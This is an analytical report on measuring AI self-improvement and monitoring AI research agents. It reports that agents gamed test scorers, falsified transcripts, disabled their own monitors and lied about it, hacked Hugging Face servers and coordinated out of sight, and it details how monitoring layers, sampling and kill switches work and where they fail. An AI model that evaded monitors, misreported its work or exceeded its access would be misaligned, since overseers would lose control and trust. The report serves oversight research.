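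A single horizon also doesn't show how widely performance differs between kinds of research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have eight to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. A company whose research depends on such debugging would gain less from a model with a long horizon than it might expect.

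### Has the pace doubled, and did AI cause it?

Anthropic's threshold depends partly on a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The company has looked for such a doubling using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic picks a model at which the pace may have changed, then compares the slope of the scores before and after that model.

The measured speedup depends heavily on which model marks the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, reports two of Anthropic's calculations from around the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the break at Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Both calculations use the same scores, but the first falls just short of the doubling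 needed and the second is more than twice that threshold.

Most of the difference comes from Mythos Preview. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new tier of larger models. If so, the extra computing power may have produced a one-off jump. The technology writer Ramez Naam adjusted Anthropic's scores to match Epoch's public ones and found a less impressive improvement. But he used Claude for the analysis, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude made mistakes, because at least one older model's score doesn't match the published figure. Neither reading is secure, because each depends on a single model.

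In its September 2026 system card, the safety report for a new model, Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic reportedly said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold, but this doesn't establish such an acceleration, because a model that could replace the company's researchers would also meet the threshold, whatever the pace. METR later estimated that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, which is better evidence but doesn't show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

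AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code at the time, so AI can't have done much of the research behind either change. A trigger based only on the pace of progress could easily have gone off in 2024 without any self-improvement.

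To isolate AI's contribution, a developer would have to estimate how fast its research would have progressed without AI. That estimate gets harder every year as more of the staff's methods depend on AI and fewer teams work without it.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits uses perplexity, which avoids the question of cause. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. If the mean is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

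The average here is a geometric mean, so two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 also give a perplexity of 8, because the square root of 1/2 × 1/32 is 1/8. For a text of N tokens, in which the model gives the actual tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its recent score of just under 0.8 means a perplexity of about 2.2, or an average probability of about 45 percent. In the range that most concerns Pachocki, 0.68 to 0.70, the average probability would be about 50 percent. Because that range is only 0.02 wide, small differences in how companies run the test would matter a great deal.

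Perplexity needs no human experts to set a baseline, and it can still register progress because models are far from predicting text perfectly. Researchers can also use a fixed score to measure how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that over seven years, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on this kind of measure by a factor of 700, or about two and a half times a year.

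Companies can't directly compare perplexity scores when their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while another divides it into 200 longer tokens and has a perplexity of 12. The second score looks worse, but that model gave the whole passage a higher probability because it had fewer tokens to predict. Companies could fix this by scoring each character instead of each token. They would also have to agree on the text, since computer code is more predictable than conversation, and keep it secret so that no model could train on it.

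The larger problem is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining, and a shared, secret test wouldn't change that. Reinforcement learning, better tools or more time to reason can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could contribute very different amounts to their successors. Perplexity could work as one part of a limit on what developers train, particularly if an outside body ran the test. But it is a poor measure of self-improvement on its own, and Pachocki is right to want other measurements too.

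### Why faster researchers need not mean equally fast progress

Making researchers four times as productive doesn't make AI progress four times as fast, because research also depends on computing power. Some of the extra experiments will also be less useful than the ones researchers would have chosen when their time was scarce. How large a productivity gain would double the overall pace of progress is disputed.

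METR staff guessed about 3.5 times. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that figure very unlikely and guesses about five times. It also interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying around eight times.

The table shows what these estimates imply if each doubling of productivity speeds up progress by the same factor. The median answer in Anthropic's poll is a fourfold gain, and the top of the range in METR's survey is a twofold gain.

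| Source of the estimate | Gain needed to double progress | Pace if staff are 4 times as productive | Pace if staff are twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands it | 8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

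A true fourfold gain in staff productivity would already have more than doubled the pace of progress by METR's guess, but increased it by less than a third by Anthropic's. Even if staff productivity were measured perfectly, people would therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Redwood's author doubts that the gain was fourfold, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it had been.

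Progress may also come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. AI helps most where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making existing code run faster. If two processes each account for half the computing cost of a training run, and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient, the whole run becomes only 1.96 times as efficient. Progress looks fast while AI is improving the first process, then stalls until AI can help with the second. There is also a limit to how much some processes can improve. If a piece of code already uses the chips at 50 percent of their capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

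### How strong the loop is now

The most careful published estimate comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no more staff or chips. They start from three approximate values:

- **Returns to research effort.** They set r to 1, because algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year.
- **Effect of better algorithms on models.** Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points.
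- **Effect of better models on research.** From February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by 16 points. If AI made staff four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9 percent.

If r is 1, progress can keep accelerating on its own only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires a gain of roughly 15 percent per point. At 9 percent per point, they multiply effort by only about 1.5, so the loop amplifies progress but fades without more people or chips.

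Even 9 percent is probably too high as an average. The fourfold gain was estimated by staff who used Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. The gain also applies to people's work, which is only one of the inputs to research.

Two other considerations suggest that the loop may be closer to self-sustaining. First, the average may hide a recent increase. If AI had made staff 1.5 times as productive over the first eight points and the remaining gain had come over the last eight, the recent figure would be about 13 percent. Second, the result is sensitive to r. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, and at 1.9 the requirement falls from 15 percent to about 8, slightly below the current estimate. The calculation is therefore a reasonable but inconclusive argument that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

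Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the critical level but are probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of the same economic study, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Their paper also gives a reason why any acceleration might be uneven. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain current progress after 2028, so developers increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Agents can generate and check such problems quickly in AI research, but biology needs slow and costly experiments.

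AI could therefore get much better at improving algorithms before it gets much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. A trigger based on broad benchmarks could miss it, because the average score might rise only modestly while the abilities that matter for self-improvement accelerated.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring this feedback loop with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast while it is below 1. A developer would want to track the number, but would first have to measure how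 much each model contributes to the next.

Forecasts of a speedup are no substitute for measuring it. In an August 2025 study, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

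AI companies already have much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Almost no public data shows how much they spend running models for research, although OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure.

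Some of the data would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. The answers would be rough, but they would help show whether adding many automated researchers could speed up progress without more computing power.

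## Can harmful behaviour be detected while AI systems do the research?

A developer could know exactly how fast its research is moving without knowing whether the agents doing it are following instructions. When those agents are helping to build the next model, their misbehaviour can affect every later model as well as the current task.

### What could go wrong inside the research

Agents that work on a new model write training code, choose data and build the automated graders that determine which behaviour training rewards. A flaw in any of these can pass to the new model, even if no model intended it. For example, if an agent writes a grader that gives full marks to programs that cheat, training strengthens cheating in the new model, which may then write graders of its own.

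A misaligned model could also cause such damage on purpose. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that agents inside a company might sabotage later research, copy their own weights off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting them. This could happen during training or internal use, so tests shortly before public release would come too late.

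Cheating on evaluations would undermine the triggers. If an agent inflates a score or deliberately does badly, the developer may act on a threshold too late or not at all.

Safety research is especially vulnerable because its results are hard to check. An agent could test a new monitor only on easy cases or leave out an awkward result. People do this too, but one model may run thousands of experiments with the same bias. A mild version of this has already appeared. OpenAI says its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to passages of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

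Agents also do things nobody asked for. In September, OpenAI published six reports on such behaviour from the previous six months. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes models that hid mistakes, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, and shared files with other agents without authorisation. Some models added invented instructions to task summaries. This is serious because an agent on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary, so an invented instruction can affect everything it does afterwards.

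People can't read enough of the research that AI systems do to catch harmful behaviour themselves, so other AI systems have to do most of the checking. By August, OpenAI's agents were already running for about three times as many hours as its staff worked.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents working together against their instructions. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent tries to break into practice software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

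Some of the tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a message board on a system the agents shared, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

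Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to produce flags, according to a summary by one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026). But they believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of their thoughts and actions, to check that they had found the flag in the intended way. They therefore spent days on the much harder problem of making a false success look genuine. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which others divided into smaller tasks. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to run experiments that would help the group.

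The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work on 11 July. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to Diario TI. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended together.

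Amodei describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective". A commenter on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation: the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful. METR's evidence about the agents' motives fits this explanation at least as well. Even this simpler explanation is not very reassuring for automated research, where agents will often work on problems that turn out to be impossible.

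More encouragingly, the agents openly discussed the cheating and the attack in their chains of thought, so a monitor would have had plenty of evidence. Diario TI reports that OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on these evaluations. The immediate failure in July was therefore a lack of monitoring, and it doesn't show that the behaviour was too subtle to detect.

However, the agents tried to falsify the evidence. They researched ways to alter or delete their transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications. The falsifications METR saw were all small, but monitors and investigators both rely on transcripts, and a more capable group of agents might have changed important parts.

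### What OpenAI watches now

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to most uses of its frontier models. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies heavily on the sandbox and on monitoring. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reports that after internal deployment, staff can give the model access to more of the internet, the company's code and its internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding systems. A model that helps write its successor's code needs some of this wider access, so its developers have to trust it more when its mistakes could spread furthest.

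OpenAI's monitoring system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), has four layers. First, small classifiers check the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it produces each token, for suspicious patterns. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI makes these classifiers very sensitive and accepts some false alarms. A separate model then checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it finds something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison is valuable after July because an agent that falsified its transcript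 would also have to falsify the logs to avoid detection.

Because the classifiers might not recognise a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 percent of the activity they don't flag. If the classifiers missed a behaviour completely, each instance would have a one in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer, and if it occurred 60 times, the chance that at least one instance did would be about 95 percent. Random sampling is therefore useful for finding habitual misbehaviour but would probably miss a single act of sabotage. OpenAI sends all activity from frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding work straight to the reviewing model, bypassing the classifiers.

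This monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If an alert suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

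To test the system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real breach of Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would detect an unfamiliar incident. Diario TI also notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

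The real incident in September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot, is better evidence. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

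OpenAI responded by building Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The software running the model checks with Control Room before it generates anything, so a stop works even if the job's own code doesn't respond to it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor decides to intervene, and Control Room doesn't make that decision easier.

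In October, OpenAI's agents turned off some of their monitoring. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system disabled alerts to the company's security team because it took an instruction not to send workplace chat messages as permission to disable them. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring turned off. OpenAI doesn't know whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring, and says, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

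Both October jobs were ordinary coding work. Agents that maintain a company's research software will regularly edit code that contains monitors, and can disable one by accident. The obvious remedy is to run the monitors where agents can't edit them, as OpenAI has done with Control Room's stop mechanism.

### How many alerts would be real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful behaviour is rare. If a company had 30,000 agents, about the number on Anthropic's main internal platform, and monitors reviewed 100 episodes of each agent's work every day, they would review 3 million episodes a day. If only three of those were harmful, a monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful episodes and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones would raise about 3,000 false alarms a day and at most three correct ones.

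Each day, the monitor then raises about 3,000 false alarms and catches an average of 2.7 harmful episodes, so only about one alert in 1,100 is real. If a person needed ten minutes for each alert, checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. They would spend nearly all their time dismissing false alarms, and could easily dismiss a real one out of habit.

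An AI investigator could make this manageable. Suppose it dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms but also 10 percent of the real ones.

| Average per day | Monitor alone | Monitor and AI investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reach a person | 3,003 | 32 |
| Real alerts among them | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful episodes missed | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Time for people to check the alerts | 500 hours | About 5 hours |

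One alert in 13 is now real, and one person could check all the alerts in a day, but the company misses about four harmful episodes a week instead of two. The figures also depend on the investigator's mistakes being independent of anything the agent does. If an agent could write an innocent explanation that convinced the investigator, the investigator would clear the most dangerous cases more often than the rest.

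Large conspiracies are much easier to catch than the example suggests. A monitor with an independent 1 percent chance of catching each of 700 agents would have a 99.9 percent chance of catching at least one. A single agent that quietly altered some training data would probably escape the same monitor. That small change could matter more for self-improvement than a conspicuous attack, because the next model would learn from it.

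Anthropic's planned "eyes on everything" system would face the same problem. No company has published the numbers needed to replace the invented ones here. For instance, CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't said how many false alerts have led it to intervene. Outsiders would need to know the false alarm rate, the detection rate for behaviour the monitors weren't designed to catch, and the number of alerts that people review.

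### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability depends on how much a model reveals. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

To measure monitorability, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model did. They might put a forbidden shortcut into a task and record which runs used it. They can then show a monitor the model's reasoning, its actions or both, and ask it to identify those runs. They also have to count how many of the other runs the monitor correctly passes, because a monitor that flagged every run would catch every use of the shortcut but be useless.

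Multiplying the share of cheats a monitor catches by the share of honest runs it passes gives a simple score. In a hypothetical example, a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 95 percent of the cheats and passes 95 percent of the honest runs, so it scores 0.90. Another monitor, which sees only the final output, catches 60 percent and passes 90 percent, so it scores 0.54. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it passes no honest runs. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone, across 13 evaluations in 24 test environments.

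A high score doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. The monitor that scored 0.90 wrongly flags 5 percent of honest runs, which would mean 150,000 false alarms a day at 3 million runs a day. Laboratory tests also usually need many examples of cheating to measure the detection rate, but the research that the monitor is supposed to protect may contain very few.

Reading a model's reasoning also works only if the model can't easily control what it writes there, because otherwise it could leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI welcomed models' difficulty in controlling their reasoning in an earlier study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

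Newer models have weakened this reassurance. OpenAI had already said that its models were becoming harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Its latest system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, and sees no plan at OpenAI to fix this. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The result applies to "some tests", which could mean a small change in artificial conditions or the start of a steady decline. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI ran the same tests on each new model and published the scores.

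Developers can't rely on training to remove harmful behaviour, because penalising a model for what it writes may only teach it to hide its reasoning. Using signs of misalignment to choose between training runs creates a weaker version of the same pressure, which is harder to avoid. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks these signs during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. If a developer abandoned every run that raised alerts and kept the first that raised none, it might have selected a well-behaved model or one whose misbehaviour its monitors couldn't detect.

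### When models recognise tests

Monitoring finds misbehaviour that has already begun, so developers also test models beforehand. OpenAI gives each new model the same set of tasks based on known failures, which shows whether those problems are getting better or worse. The failures include getting around a restriction, misleading users about an obstacle, taking a destructive action, and carrying out an unauthorised request from another agent.

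This comparison becomes less reliable if models recognise the tests. Testers found that GPT-6 Astra did so about half the time, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it. As models improve, they get better at noticing made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to tempt them, so a newer model may recognise a test that seemed realistic to an older one.

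A model that recognises when it is being tested can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It looks safer if it behaves well only during tests. OpenAI found the opposite effect in one study, where models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this depends partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that interpreted a test as a measure of hacking skill might treat a warning as an obstacle to overcome.

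Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the test is useful for choosing between two models, but it doesn't show whether the better one is safe enough. A trigger or a safety case needs an estimate of how often a model will misbehave in real work, and that estimate is distorted when models recognise that they are being tested.

To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. When it tests agents, another model simulates the tools' replies, using a copy of the original code and a record of what the tools returned. But the agent can still tell from a mistake in the simulation that the task isn't real.

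Very rare behaviour would be hard to detect even with perfectly realistic tests. In the alert example, one episode in a million is harmful. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher than that, a developer would need about 3 million independent test runs with no failures. A few thousand clean runs can rule out a common problem, but not one that would still appear several times a day across a large company.

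OpenAI therefore also uses auditing agents, which search for misbehaviour instead of waiting for it. An auditor changes a task or its environment, watches how the model responds, and adjusts its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns such findings into fixed tests and wants the audits to become a central source of evidence for its safety cases.

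### Using AI to make AI safer

Some people hope that automated research will speed up safety work as well as other research, for example through auditing agents. According to Fortune, some also think recursive self-improvement could produce a breakthrough in AI safety. If they are right, slowing all automated research would delay that breakthrough too.

Anthropic's April experiment is the most direct evidence. Its agents did far better than two people on the problem of supervising a stronger model. AI can evidently do useful alignment research, then, when people choose the problem and can score the answer. But the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's larger models, and larger models are the ones a developer most needs to supervise.

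The Hugging Face investigation also relied on AI. Three people couldn't read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free model access from OpenAI. But they describe the agents as "often-unreliable", and one of their automated classifiers was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs.

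An AI auditor is most trustworthy when it reports something that people can verify, such as a model's use of somebody else's password, which a person can check in the records. When an auditor reports that it searched for a week and found nothing, the model may be safe, but the auditor may also have searched badly or share the model's blind spots. A developer has little protection against shared blind spots if it uses agents from one model family to build, test and approve their successor.

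Better monitoring might also make developers complacent. OpenAI suspended internal use of an unreleased autonomous model until it had built new safeguards, because the model kept getting around its restrictions to finish its tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praises that decision but argues that catching a model's escape attempts won't work in the long term if the model keeps getting better at them. He compares repeatedly patching the latest problem to sitting on a time bomb. Monitoring does give researchers the examples of misbehaviour they need to find its cause, so his objection applies to a developer that fixes the sandbox each time but leaves the training unchanged.

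### What incident investigations can establish

After an alarm, someone has to investigate the cause. OpenAI's reporting process lets employees flag a possible incident, which safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to make public. A separate track covers complex cases that involve outsiders, such as the Hugging Face attack.

According to The Decoder, METR says an investigation should describe the models and safeguards involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should then look for the cause, check whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner.

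METR's investigation in August covered mostly the basic facts. It did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's planned fixes. The investigators also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced their drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but the public still has no independent account of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would behave this way.

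Outsiders also don't know how common such incidents are. OpenAI warned that its six reports described individual cases and were not evidence of how often they happen. In a lawsuit against the company, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, and the total would depend heavily on what counts as an incident.

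Outside evaluators will next test the monitoring more directly. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

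## When should a trigger fire, and how much time would it buy?

Even with better measurements and monitors, somebody would still have to decide which readings are serious enough to act on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a significant security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute, a US think tank, started the initiative to work out thresholds and escalation procedures with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies, but its announcement doesn't give any numbers for the thresholds.

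### The parts of a trigger

To agree on a trigger, people have to settle six questions: what to measure, which reading counts, how long the reading must last, who declares it, what has to stop, and what lets work resume. The table applies these questions to three of the developers' thresholds and to a critic's alternative. That alternative, proposed in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, is to halt when METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, reaches two months.

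| | OpenAI's Critical test | Anthropic's automated R&D threshold | Pachocki's shared limit | The critic's red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Research skill, or time per generation of models | Ability to replace research staff, or pace of progress | Perplexity and other measurements | METR's time horizon |
| Level | Superhuman, or five times the 2024 pace | The entire research staff, or twice the expected pace | Not set | Two months |
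| Duration | "Several months" for the pace | Long enough to look like a lasting trend | None | None |
| Who declares it | OpenAI | Anthropic | Not set | An independent body |
| What stops | Further development | Nothing, unless conditions about rivals hold | Models beyond the limit | Development |
| What ends it | OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | A strong safety argument, or the loss of Anthropic's lead | A milestone in monitoring | Not set |

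Someone will have to fill the gaps in the table later, probably under commercial pressure. Even the filled cells leave some room for discretion. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Rodriguez paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." A careless rival could therefore make it easier for OpenAI to end a halt at Critical.

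What a trigger stops matters as much as when it fires. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman wrote in September that the companies' older frameworks focused mainly on deploying finished models, and that the industry now has to look at how it develops them. OpenAI therefore writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. This moves the decision to before the capability exists, but it relies on OpenAI's forecast of what the run will produce.

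### Early signs and late signs

A leading indicator gives developers time to prepare but may be a false alarm, while a lagging indicator is more convincing but comes after the acceleration has already happened. OpenAI's Critical test includes one of each, and a critic thinks both fire too late.

A developer meets the lagging indicator when a generation of improvement takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for "several months". If that means three months, about three generations pass before the developer meets it, equal to 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The critic takes "several" to mean six months, which gives about six generations, or two and a half years of progress. The critic rounds this up to three years.

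Even that reading is charitable, because it assumes that the pace jumps to fivefold and stays there. The critic expects it to soon reach ten or 20 times the 2024 pace. If it were fivefold for two months, tenfold for the next two and twentyfold for the last two, the six months would contain 70 months of progress at the 2024 pace, or nearly six years.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, thinks even larger gains are possible. He wrote that if AI research became fully automated, six months could produce more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers developed the transformer. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano considers the evidence uncertain. If he is right, a developer could wait the full six months and find that the rapid progress it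 had wanted to prevent had already happened.

OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, ought to fire before this happens. The critic dismisses it, arguing that a model better than the best human researchers comes too late to be a warning. The indicator could also never fire. A very large number of agents, each only as good as an ordinary researcher, might raise the pace fivefold without any of them being superhuman, and then only the lagging indicator would detect the speedup.

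The critic's own red line is easier to apply. A good researcher takes about two months, or roughly 330 working hours, to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept, so a model with a two-month horizon would succeed at a whole research project about half the time. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. If horizons double every four months, a model would reach 330 hours in autumn 2027. That is less than a year from December 2026, while the critic had in mind "roughly, hopefully, two years". To measure a horizon that long, METR would need tasks twenty times as long as the longest it can now measure reliably.

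The critic concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary but thinks a concrete commitment matters more than the exact figure. A commenter on the post would rather stop immediately, arguing that every new model shortens the remaining path to superintelligence and makes a later pause harder. The critic agrees that this would be ideal but expects people to accept a future stopping point more readily than an immediate one. That is probably true, but people who accept any future stopping point now may object once it is close.

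### False alarms

Requiring a speedup to last for a set time before the trigger fires protects against false alarms. Suppose measurement error creates a 10 percent chance in a normal month that the pace wrongly appears to have doubled. A trigger that needs one such month would go off falsely about once a year. If it needed three in a row, and the errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm in a year would be about 1 percent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a single unusual model can distort the trend for months, so the longer wait would prevent fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

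A false alarm stops work unnecessarily and may also lead people to ignore the next alarm. METR's November report on the speed of research at Anthropic led many forecasters to expect powerful AI much sooner. Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Christiano wrote of a "material risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #194* that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will call these forecasters discredited and use that to dismiss every later warning. He thinks they should lose only a little credibility, about as much as Nate Silver, the election forecaster who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won.

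If developers agree to pause whenever a catastrophe looks 20 percent likely, and they estimate the odds well, four in five pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. They should explain this when they adopt the rule, because it will be very hard to explain afterwards.

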